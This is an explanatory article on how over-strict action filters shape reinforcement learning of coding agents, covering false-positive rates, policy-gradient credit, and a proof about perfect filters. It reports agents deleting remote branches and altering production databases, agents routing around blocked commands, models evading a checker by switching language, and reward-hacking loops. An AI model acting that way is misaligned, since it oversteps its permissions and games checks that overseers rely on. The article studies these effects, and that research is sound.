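# Over-restrictive action filters in reinforcement learning: what agents fail to learn when needed actions are blocked

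## Action filters, false positives and the three costs of blocking too much

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. For coding agents, the policy is a large language model, and an action is text that other software carries out, such as a shell command or a file edit.

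An action filter, or shield, checks each action an agent proposes and blocks or replaces those it classes as unsafe before they reach the environment. Developers use filters because agents learn by trial and error, and some of the actions they try can do damage, such as deleting data. But a filter can also mistakenly block a harmless action that the task requires. If this happens throughout training, the agent may never learn to use that action.

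### One rollout of a coding agent

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a typical setup. Each task comes with an issue (a GitHub-style bug report or request), a set of failing tests, and a sandbox containing a snapshot of the project's code. The sandbox is an isolated environment that should keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. The agent can run any shell command, search and open files, replace a range of lines, and end the rollout by submitting.

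Suppose the issue reports that a function returns dates in the wrong order. The agent lists the files, searches for the function, reads it, changes two lines and runs the tests. One test still fails, so the agent edits the code again and submits. In *Agent-RLVR* (2025), the tests that determine the reward include regression tests, which check that the rest of the code still works, and focused tests, which check that the fix resolves the issue. If they pass, the reward is 1. The training algorithm then makes the commands used in successful attempts more likely.

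That reward doesn't measure damage done along the way. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how developers train such agents, gives the example of an agent that deletes system files to free up space and gets the same reward if the task succeeds. The survey adds that a terminal or a cloud account, unlike a simulated game, has states that no restart can undo. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, says that an agent that can take real actions must train against a sandboxed copy, fake back-end services or a dry-run mode, because exploration includes actions that nobody anticipated.

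The worry also applies outside training. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour. Its entries include an agent deleting remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and attempts to change the structure of a production database.

### Where the filter sits and what forms it takes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. Either works in a game with only a few moves. A shell accepts an unlimited number of commands, so the filter can't list every safe one and naturally goes after the choice. The agent writes a command, the filter inspects it, and the agent receives either the command's output or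 a refusal.

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) uses the simplest definition of a shield, a function that takes a state and an action and returns 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. The state matters because the same deletion command can clear clutter in one folder and destroy needed files in another. A rule that looks only at the command will get one of the two cases wrong.

Many practical rules look only at the command. A blocklist forbids certain commands and allows all others, and an allowlist does the reverse. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions finer versions, including Progent, a policy language that grants each tool call the least privilege it needs, and POLAR, which blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. A learned classifier is a model that reads the proposed call and estimates whether it is dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode for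 Claude Code* describes one that reviews each tool call before it runs, replacing the older practice of asking the user to approve every file write and shell command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier is now standard on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

Other measures restrict the agent's environment. A network block cuts the sandbox off from the internet, either completely or except for approved addresses. Developers can also remove tools. The agent in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) has five, for viewing files, editing them, running shell commands, running tests and submitting. Without the shell tool, it could not delete files, install packages or use version control. Developers can also withhold data. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) keeps credentials and the grader's records outside the sandbox, so the agent cannot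 open them. Missing tools and data do not appear in a log of blocked actions.

### The rule against "rm"

Suppose a blocklist has one entry, `rm`, the Unix command that deletes files. The rule exists because `rm -rf ~` erases the user's home directory and can't be undone.

Suppose the project contains a build folder with compiled files left over from an earlier version. The agent corrects the source code, but the test program keeps loading the old compiled copy, so the tests fail until the folder is deleted. The rule also blocks `rm -rf build/`, even though it is a needed action, meaning a safe action without which the agent does the task worse or cannot do it at all.

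| | The filter blocks it | The filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** | True positive: `rm -rf ~` | False negative: a Python script that erases the home directory without using `rm` |
| **Safe action** | False positive: `rm -rf build/` | True negative: running the tests |

A "positive" is any action that the filter flags, whether or not it is harmful. The false-positive rate is the share of safe actions that the filter blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of Anthropic's classifier on 253 actions. The classifier blocked 27 harmful actions and 22 safe ones, and let through 115 harmful actions and 89 safe ones. Its false-positive rate was therefore 22 out of 111, or 19.8%, and its false-negative rate was 115 out of 142, or 81.0%.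 The testers deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so these rates do not represent everyday use. Although the false-positive rate was 19.8%, close to half of the blocks (22 of 49) hit safe actions.

A filter's false positives depend heavily on how it recognises commands. A rule that blocks anything containing "rm" will also block opening a file named `transform.py`. Classifiers avoid this error but make others. In *Parallax* (2026), a classifier trained on prompt injections (text meant to hijack a model) flagged 14 of 50 ordinary development actions, including file writes and deletions, when it ran on every type of action. It was fully confident each time.

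If two filters stop the same harms, the more permissive one blocks fewer safe actions. For example, a rule that allows deletion only inside the build folder is more permissive than a ban on `rm` but protects the home directory equally well. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) calls the most permissive safe filter "perfect" or "least-restrictive". This filter intervenes if and only if an action would take the system out of the set of states from which it can stay safe.

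Network access and version control also have both harmful and useful applications. An agent with an open connection could upload a password or download the published fix for the bug it should be solving. But most projects list the outside libraries they need in a file, and the tests may not start until someone downloads those libraries. According to a summary by gu-log (2026), Anthropic's default rules make an exception for installing packages that the project declares. An agent can use Git, a version control tool, to rewrite the project's history or delete a colleague's branch, but also to find the change that introduced a bug. With `git bisect`, the agent tests the version halfway between a good one and a bad one, then continues the search in whichever half contains the fault. About ten test runs are enough for a thousand changes. But each step swaps the files in the working folder, which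 a crude rule can easily misclassify as tampering.

### Three costs, and an effect that is not one of them

If the ban on `rm` applies during training, the filter refuses every attempt to delete the stale build folder, even over a few thousand rollouts. The agent never gets the tests to pass by deleting it. `rm` appears many times in a language model's pretraining text, so the agent can already produce the command, but it gets no practice in deciding when a folder is disposable, checking that nothing in it is irreplaceable, and getting the path right.

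Blocking an action also keeps the agent from situations it could reach only by taking that action. A clean rebuild, for example, might reveal a compiler error that the old files had masked. If the agent can't delete those files, it never sees the error or learns to fix it, even though the fix itself requires no deletion. This reduces exploration coverage, the share of relevant states and actions that the agent experiences during training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the effect on a small scale. Agents under a less conservative shield could generally explore more freely than agents under a shield that the system built up from its own estimates. At the first major update of the estimated shield, reward dropped because the agent in effect faced a different environment, then recovered as the policy adapted.

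The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can reliably infer from recorded data the consequences of actions that never appear in it. A strict filter leaves the same kind of gap in the data an agent collects for itself, which is why unvisited states matter.

Another cost is lower task success, the share of tasks the agent completes. It is the easiest of the three costs to see, and it can change independently of the other two. If the filter blocks `rm`, the agent may learn to move the build folder elsewhere, so the tests pass but the agent gets no practice at deleting safely. Conversely, an agent that has already learned to delete folders will fail the task if someone adds the filter later, even though it has lost no skill.

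People often confuse these costs with another effect of filters, which is that an agent kept from every hazard does not learn to avoid hazards by itself. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained in grid worlds with lava tiles, under a shield that removed unsafe moves at every step. The paper describes this effect as a benefit, because the agent can concentrate on its task and need not discover avoidance by trial and error. The drawback comes after training, when, according to *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the shield has to stay on in deployment to guarantee safety.

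This effect comes from the true positives, so a filter with no false positives would still produce it. The three costs come from blocks on safe actions and need a different remedy. If developers relax the ban so that the agent can delete build folders, it gets its practice back but learns nothing about leaving home directories alone. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* also tried penalising the agent for blocked proposals, which gives it a reason to avoid hazards. Under an over-strict filter, the same penalty would fall on needed actions.

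### In training, in use, or both

The harm from a false positive depends on when the filter is active. If developers let the agent practise freely in a sandbox and attach the filter only at release, a false positive lowers task success but leaves the learned skill intact. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that a policy trained this way may never learn to act safely without the filter.

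If a filter blocks file deletion during training but is removed at deployment, the agent will be able to delete files but will never have done so, and it won't have learned which deletions are dangerous. Its mistakes will also now have real consequences.

While the filter stays on, the missing skill is hard to notice because the filter would block its use anyway. The gap becomes apparent when someone relaxes the rule or gives the agent a task that needs the blocked action. According to the textbook, a policy trained this way may come to rely on the filter. The textbook also describes a variant, filter-aware learning, in which the training objective accounts for the filter's corrections so that the policy learns to propose safe actions directly.

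### What the usual measures miss

The false-positive rate depends heavily on what is counted. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested classifiers that checked each proposed action against 23 rules. With one-sentence rules, the eight leading models raised a false alarm on 1.2–2.7% of individual rule checks but interrupted 12–32% of harmless actions, because one false alarm among the 23 checks is enough to interrupt an action. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) distinguishes flagging a call from stopping it. Its guards can respond at five levels, and only the highest prevents execution. Even a correctly counted low rate can mislead. If a filter blocks only one safe action in a hundred, but that action is always the deletion a task needs, the agent fails every task of that type.

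The intervention rate is the share of the agent's proposals that the filter overrides. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines it as

$$\mathrm{IR} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d}\big[\,\mathbb{I}(\pi(x) \notin c(x))\,\big],$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the action the policy proposes in state $x$, $c(x)$ is the set of actions the shield allows there, the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the proposal falls outside that set, and $d$ is the distribution of states that the agent visits with the shield on. On that paper's reading, a high rate means that shield and agent are out of line with each other. The formula does not distinguish a correct block from a mistaken one, and it counts only what the agent still proposes. An agent that has given up on `rm` after a thousand refusals scores zero, and so does an agent that never needed it. A rate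 that falls during training may therefore be good news or bad.

Measuring coverage avoids this problem when all the state-action pairs can be listed. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses a small file-system sandbox with 96 live state-action pairs, so it can report the percentage that the shield forbids. Nobody has such a list for a real shell. Jiang and colleagues suggest tracking how widely the policy spreads its choices and how varied its tool calls are. This would reveal a general narrowing, but not whether any of the missing actions mattered.

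The remaining measure is the difference in task success with the filter on and off. For an agent trained without a filter, this difference is a fair estimate of how much the filter lowers task success in use, provided the test includes tasks that need actions the filter blocks. An agent trained under the filter still lacks practice with those actions when the filter is switched off, so a small difference could mean either that the filter is harmless or that the agent never learned to use them. Telling these apart requires a second agent, trained without the filter or with a more permissive filter, and a test of both agents with the filter off. Sorting failures by cause can't replace this comparison, because it can miss failures that come from lack of practice. *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports task success, unsafe behaviour and over-refusal separately, and it excludes ordinary failures of capability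 from the over-refusal count unless the record of the attempt shows that the agent misjudged what was safe or permitted. If an agent botches a deletion because a filter never let it practise, that scheme would most likely count the error as an ordinary failure of capability.

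## How a blocked action drops out of learning

The way training uses rewards to update the policy keeps an agent from getting better at deleting folders while `rm` is banned.

### From reward to update

Developers usually train language-model agents with a policy-gradient method. After each batch of scored rollouts, the algorithm moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

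Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the attempt went than average. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The sum includes only actions the agent chose in states it reached.

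Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common version for language models, obtains the advantage by running the same task several times and comparing the results. Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, give the formula as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. GRPO applies $A_i$ to every token, or fragment of text, that the model wrote in that rollout. If 4 of 16 rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

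Suppose the filter refuses `rm -rf build/` in one of these rollouts and the tests then fail. The command was the right one, but it gets the rollout's −0.58, so the agent becomes slightly less likely to write it. The command can earn credit for its effect only if it runs, clears the folder and lets the tests pass.

A refused command can still receive credit by accident. If the agent tries `rm`, gets a refusal, moves the folder elsewhere and passes the tests, GRPO reinforces every token in the rollout, including those in the useless `rm` attempt.

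A preemptive shield, by contrast, removes actions before the agent chooses. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) showed that the gradient for a masked action's score is zero, so that step neither raises nor lowers the score. The action's probability can still drift, because updates from other steps and tasks change the same parameters. How much of a pretrained skill survives this drift seems to depend on the model. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), training without access to an image-zoom tool reduced later use of the tool to nearly zero in one model but had much less effect on another that could already use it well.

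### Groups in which every rollout fails

If every rollout in a group fails, every $r_i$ is 0 and so is the mean. The numerator of each rollout's advantage is then zero, so the group produces no update. (The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator or set the advantage to zero.) The same happens if every rollout succeeds. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that GRPO can learn only from tasks with mixed results.

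Changing the details of the formula doesn't solve this because, according to *Selective Rollout* (2026), any baseline computed from the group gives zero advantage when all the rewards are equal. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards such groups and draws new tasks, but only after running the rollouts. If the training objective penalizes drift from a reference model, an equal-reward group contributes only that penalty to the update, as *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) points out. In that paper's runs with phone-operating agents, equal-reward groups persisted throughout training and tended to become more common.

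Agents seem to perform worse when they have more tasks without a single success. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two GRPO variants and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct rollout and relative performance. This is weak evidence that such problems cause worse performance, since a worse model will fail more problems anyway.

Some training methods also score individual steps. In *TRCA* (2026), these scores become the main way to tell rollouts apart when all of them fail. A step score could credit an agent for correctly identifying a folder as disposable even if the filter then blocks the deletion, but the agent couldn't learn from that score what would have happened if the deletion had gone through.

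A filter can also remove a task before training begins. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran its starting model four times on each candidate coding task. It dropped the tasks the model always solved, kept about 5,000 with mixed results, and added a sample of 1,000 that the model always failed. If a filter were active during such screening, a task that needed a blocked action would look the same as one that was too hard, and might never enter the training set.

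### Random blocks and a fixed rule

In this example, an agent without a filter solves a task in 25% of rollouts, and every successful rollout needs three gated calls, meaning calls that a filter would check. If training uses groups of 16 rollouts, each group has a $1 - 0.75^{16}$, or 99.0%, chance of containing at least one success for the agent to learn from.

A filter might block each safe call with a probability of 8.5%, a rate that comes from tests of a filter on already trained agents. If the blocks are independent and the agent can't retry, all three calls get through with probability $0.915^3$, or 76.6%, so the success rate falls to 19.2%. The chance of at least one success in the group is still 96.7%.

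In the final case, a fixed rule that always blocks one of the three calls replaces the random filter. No rollout can then succeed, however many are run.

| Filter | Rollouts that succeed | Groups of 16 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 99.0% |
| Random blocks on 8.5% of safe calls | 19.2% | 96.7% |
| Fixed rule against one needed call | 0% | 0% |

Random blocks weaken the learning signal but don't reverse it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, gives the factor that scales the signal as $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and $\rho^-$ is the share of correct answers it rejects. In the example, the filter turns 23.4% of would-be successes into failures and never turns a failure into a success, so $J$ is 0.766. The signal is therefore about a quarter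 weaker before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The blocks also move the task's success rate further from 50%, where *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds that GRPO's gradient is largest.

Retrying widens the gap between the two filters. If the agent can repeat each refused call once and the second decision is independent of the first, the chance of losing a call falls from 8.5% to 0.7%, and success recovers to 24.5%. Under the fixed rule, every retry is refused. These wasted turns may also do some harm. *T²PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) attributes training collapse in multi-turn tasks to actions that neither reduce the agent's uncertainty nor advance the task, and repeating a refused command fits that description.

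The size of these effects depends on what happens after a block. After a denial message, the agent still has time to try something else. A penalty can give different rewards to rollouts in a group where every rollout failed, and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards then turns even a tiny penalty into a strong push against the needed action. Ending the episode cuts off everything that could have followed, and if each step is penalized, it can also make early failure attractive. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) found that agents in a grid game learned to walk into water, which ended the episode before more step penalties built up.

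### The same average rate, two different results

The table compares a filter that blocks 8.5% of safe calls with a rule that always blocks a needed call, so it doesn't hold the average rate constant. To hold it constant, consider 1,000 tasks like the one above, with 3,000 gated calls in total. A fixed rule that always blocks the same 255 calls, each in a different task, has a false-positive rate of 8.5%. Those 255 tasks become impossible, and the success rate on the other 745 stays at 25%. Average success is then 18.6%, close to the 19.2% under random blocks.

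Average success differs little between random blocks and the fixed rule. With random blocks, each of the 1,000 tasks still produces a success in almost every group, but with the fixed rule, 255 tasks never produce one, so the agent learns nothing from them about the calls they need. Systematic false positives therefore damage learning far more than random ones with the same average rate, at least where the agent has no other way to finish the task.

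Direct evidence on this comparison comes from faulty reward checkers, which reject correct answers after the agent has given them. Researchers call this error a false negative, but it corresponds to a filter's false positive because legitimate work is rejected in both cases. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained agents with faulty checkers on agentic tasks, so applying these results to action filters is an extrapolation.

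Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small language models on sums of decimal numbers and built faults into the checker. Rejecting correct answers at random mostly slowed learning. A fixed rule that rejected every answer in English also only slowed it. At first the checker rejected nearly every answer. Then the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

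These models could get around the rule without changing the arithmetic, so their recovery only seems to contradict the worked example. Egashira and colleagues add that if a checker rejects everything from one domain, training on that domain can at best plateau, because it provides no useful signal. The same applies to a task that can't succeed without a blocked call. The Qwen model recovered but had stopped answering in English, which the main score didn't capture because it measured arithmetic.

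Random errors aren't always mild either. Gupta and Joshi report that a Qwen model trained with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% without errors, while a Llama model collapsed when the rewards for 30% were flipped. Flipping rewards is harsher than filtering because it also rewards wrong answers, but the difference between the two models suggests that tolerance for noise depends heavily on the model.

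### Long tasks and the independence assumption

Three gated calls is a small number for a coding agent. If a rollout contains 50 safe gated calls and each has an independent 8.5% chance of being blocked, 98.8% of such rollouts will contain at least one wrongly blocked call ($1 - 0.915^{50}$). If the chance is 0.4% per call, 18.2% will.

A false positive doesn't always ruin a rollout, because many calls are optional and many blocks are easy to resolve. The worst case is a task that needs all 50 calls and allows no retries. From the same 25% baseline, the success rate would fall to 20.5% at the lower false-positive rate, and 97.4% of groups would contain a success. At the higher false-positive rate, the success rate would fall to 0.3%, and only 4.6% of groups would contain a success. So on a long enough task, random false positives can be nearly as damaging as a fixed rule. The few groups with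 a success won't help much, since *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that an update based on one or two successes is noisy.

All these figures assume that verdicts are independent. A static rule, such as a blocklist, breaks this assumption because it gives the same verdict on the same command every time, so the 98.8% figure is a poor guide to what it would do. If a task needs `rm`, all 16 rollouts meet the refusal, whereas every rollout of a task that doesn't need `rm` can avoid it. An agent can run the same permitted test command 50 times without a false positive, but it meets 50 if it needs to delete 50 temporary files.

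A learned classifier probably falls in between, since similar calls in similar circumstances tend to get similar scores. As a rough comparison from reward checkers, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based checker's failures had an intraclass correlation of 0.53 across eight rollouts of the same question, where 0 would mean no clustering and 1 would mean the rollouts always failed together. They caution that question difficulty may explain part of this. Still, the result suggests that multiplying probabilities call by call can badly understate how often a whole group fails.

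### States beyond the blocked action

The policy-gradient formula covers only states that the agent visits, so when the filter blocks a call, the agent also misses practice at everything that depends on that call. For example, if the filter forbids downloading a library that the tests need, the agent gets no training in reading test failures or checking a fix.

A block early in a task therefore usually reduces coverage more than a block near the end. If the filter blocks only the final clean-up, the agent still practises most of the work.

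The agent's behaviour in unvisited states can nevertheless change, and usually for the worse. A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so when an action repeatedly fails in familiar states, the network also becomes less likely to choose it elsewhere. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied this effect in games. They considered an action $a$ that is useless in every state visited so far but necessary in a state $s^*$ that the agent hasn't reached. After $T$ updates,

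$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K_T$ adds up the downward pressure that carries over from visited states. The proof requires that a better action was always available in those states and that the network represents $s^*$ in a similar way to them.

In Craftax, a dungeon game with 43 actions, the action for going downstairs works only on a staircase. The probability that an agent on a staircase would choose this action fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It then stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames, which kept the agent from reaching the deeper floors. Adding a bonus for varied behaviour keeps the probability above a minimum but does not eliminate the problem.

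A filter that refused deletion in most folders but allowed it in one could produce the same pressure. By the time the agent reached the permitted folder, it might have largely stopped trying to delete anything. But the Craftax agents began with all actions equally likely, whereas a language model already strongly favors some actions after pretraining. The rate of decline in Craftax is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a coding agent would stop trying a blocked action.

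Zabounidis and colleagues also trained agents with a mask that removed invalid actions. This prevented the suppression, but the agents never learned to recognise where an action was valid. In Craftax, one type of agent scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 after the researchers removed it.

### Workarounds that the agent keeps

When an agent gets around a ban, for example by renaming the build folder, training reinforces the workaround. If only one rollout in 16 passes, and it does so this way, its advantage is +3.87 and the other 15 get −0.26 each. Within a few updates, the workaround may become the agent's normal method.

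Agents can abandon an action in this way even when no filter blocks it. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), agents that answered questions about images could zoom in with a tool. They used it in about 20% of early attempts but about 2% after 80 training steps, while accuracy rose to 59.2%. In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026), agents that queried a database of linked facts went from three calls per question to one within 50 steps in all four training runs. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), an agent trained with a standard method improved in training as it stopped using its tools, but a method that preserved tool use did better on unseen problems.

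Kang and colleagues use failure rates to explain this kind of decline. Their agents used tools in 20–35% of rollouts. On about 40% of the questions where an agent tried a tool, every rollout that used one failed, compared with about 25% for rollouts without tools. When all the tool-using rollouts failed, their tool calls got a negative advantage if another rollout in the group succeeded without a tool, and zero advantage if none did. A filter that refuses some tool calls would add to these failures.

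Their remedy is to keep the agent's reasoning up to the failed call, sample several new versions of the call, and learn from any that succeed. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy by 1.8 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. The method would help against random blocks, but under a static ban every new version of `rm` would also be refused.

The agent may also keep its workaround after someone lifts the ban. If it tries `rm` in one rollout in 1,000, only 1.6% of 16-rollout groups contain an attempt. Even then, passing by deletion earns the same reward of 1 as passing by renaming, so the update doesn't favour the cleaner method unless the reward also counts time or tidiness. Once the workaround succeeds in all 16 rollouts, every advantage is zero and the reward no longer moves the policy towards another method.

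Encouraging the agent to explore may not be enough to bring a blocked action back into learning. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models on a racing game in which stepping back and forth over one tile earned reward without completing a lap. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters settled into this loop. They earned a reward of about 22 but scored near 0 on the intended task, where completing laps would have scored about 50. They never sampled the better strategy, so the training algorithm, GRPO, could not compare it with the loop. A small bonus for random variation did not stop the looping, and a larger one made the models incoherent. In a related game, a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed a similar outcome. Neither game had a filter, so the better strategy was available throughout.

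## Proofs about when a filter leaves the best safe policy within reach

A fixed rule against a needed action can keep an agent from ever learning it, but filtering need not cause lasting loss. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac prove that an agent trained under a perfect filter can still reach the best safe policy. They posted the proof in October 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI. If the filter is stricter than perfect, a related argument bounds the return the agent can lose.

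### What makes a filter perfect

The proof uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the probability of each reward and next state depends only on the current state $s$ and the agent's action $a$. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

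The failure set contains every state that must never occur. In the paper's experiments with a simulated car, these are the states where the car comes within 2 cm of an obstacle. A car speeding towards a wall may not have failed yet but may be unable to stop, so the proof uses $\Omega^*$, the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever with certainty. An action is safe in state $s$ if every next state it could lead to is in $\Omega^*$, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of these actions.

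A filter $\phi$ takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action that the environment will execute. It is perfect if, in every state in $\Omega^*$,

$$\phi(s,a) \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ for every } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The condition on the left rules out false negatives, and the condition on the right rules out false positives.

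The filtered decision process is the original process with this filter built in. The agent proposes $a$, the environment executes $\phi(s,a)$, and the reward and next state follow from the executed action. The agent needs no information about the filter.

### The theorem

The theorem assumes that every training episode starts in $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment and the filter don't change over time. It has three parts:

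1. The agent never leaves $\Omega^*$ during training, whatever policies the algorithm tries.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with fixed rules and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process.
3. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered process, the same policy run through the same filter comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return of any safe policy in the original process.

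The safety guarantee holds because the agent starts in $\Omega^*$ and every action the filter allows or substitutes keeps it there. Existing convergence proofs still apply because the filtered process is an ordinary decision process with fixed rules. The learning algorithm must still meet its own conditions for convergence, such as trying the relevant actions often enough.

The proof of optimality compares equations for the value of a state, or the best return available from it, in the original and filtered processes. In each equation, the value is the maximum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. In the original process, a safe agent can choose only safe actions. In the filtered process, it can propose any action, but only safe actions run, and every safe action runs if proposed. Both equations therefore take the maximum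 over the same executed actions, so they are identical. This equation has only one solution, because applying it to two different guesses for the values shrinks the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. The best values in the two processes are therefore equal.

The theorem compares the agent with the best safe policy, so the agent gives up any extra reward that only a dangerous route could earn. It covers only the end result of learning and doesn't estimate how long learning takes, which Oh and colleagues leave to future work.

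Oh and colleagues describe their proof as the first of its kind, although an earlier theorem is similar. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) used a monitor that replaces each unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one. They proved that an algorithm that finds the optimal policy in the ordinary environment will find the best safe policy in the monitored one. But their proof defines safe actions as those the monitor allows. If the monitor is too restrictive, the proof still holds, but it guarantees only the best policy that the monitor allows. Oh and colleagues add the requirement that the filter allow every action that stays in $\Omega^*$.

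Hunt and colleagues also ran four simulated tasks. Their monitored agent took no unsafe actions in training, while the same algorithm without the monitor took between 3,733 and 13,983 per task. The monitored agent's final reward was equal or higher in three tasks and slightly lower in the fourth, at 0.228 against 0.233.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on two simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium. In Goal, a small car drives to a target while avoiding four pillars and the surrounding wall. In Circle, the car follows the edge of a circle as fast as it can without crossing a wall.

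Even here they could not compute a perfect filter. The exact method doesn't scale beyond six continuous state variables, and the car's observations have 72 dimensions in Goal and 40 in Circle. Instead they trained a fallback policy that tries to keep the car safe, along with a network that estimates how safe a state is. They built two filters from these:

- The value-based filter uses the network's estimate to decide whether to override a proposal.
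- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car comes safely to a stop. A stationary car can't hit anything, so this test guarantees safety.

The filtered agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control. The two baselines were SAC without a filter, where each violation ended the episode, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep the expected amount of violation within a set limit. Each method ran five times, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The paper plots returns as learning curves, so the table ranks them instead of giving exact values.

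| Method | Violations in training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, rollout-based filter | None | About equal to unfiltered SAC | Highest |
| SAC, value-based filter | Some, but fewer than either baseline | About equal to unfiltered SAC | About equal to unfiltered SAC |
| SAC, no filter | Most on Circle, second most on Goal | About equal to the filtered agents | Below the rollout-based filter |
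| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower | Very low |

With longer training, CPO caught up with the other methods on Goal and with unfiltered SAC on Circle. The rollout-based filter also sped up learning on Circle, probably because an unfiltered car often hits the wall when it drives fast.

These results show that an imperfect filter need not reduce return, but they are weak evidence about the effect of strictness. The rollout-based filter can block a safe action if the fallback policy fails to stop the car when a better one would have. Such blocks may reduce return only slightly in these tasks because good driving rarely needs borderline actions. For the value-based filter, Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the one with the best return and fewest violations, so the results don't show how a badly chosen threshold would perform. The violation counts also leave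 out the 2 million steps used to train the fallback policy, at least 13 times the number of training steps for either task.

### How much a stricter filter can cost

If a filter stops every harmful action but also blocks some safe ones, the optimality proof no longer applies, because the agent can't take every safe action. The most training can achieve is the best policy the filter allows. How much worse that policy is than the best safe policy depends on what the agent can do instead of the blocked actions.

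Let $V^*(s)$ be the best safe return from state $s$. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking the safe action $a$ once and then following the best safe policy, with no further mistaken blocks. Suppose that in every state the best allowed action is worth at most $e$ less than the best safe action, so its $Q^*$ is at least $V^*(s) - e$. Now take the policy $\pi$ that always chooses this best allowed action. If $s'$ is the next state, the policy's shortfall is

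$$V^*(s) - V^\pi(s) = \big[V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s') - V^\pi(s')\big].$$

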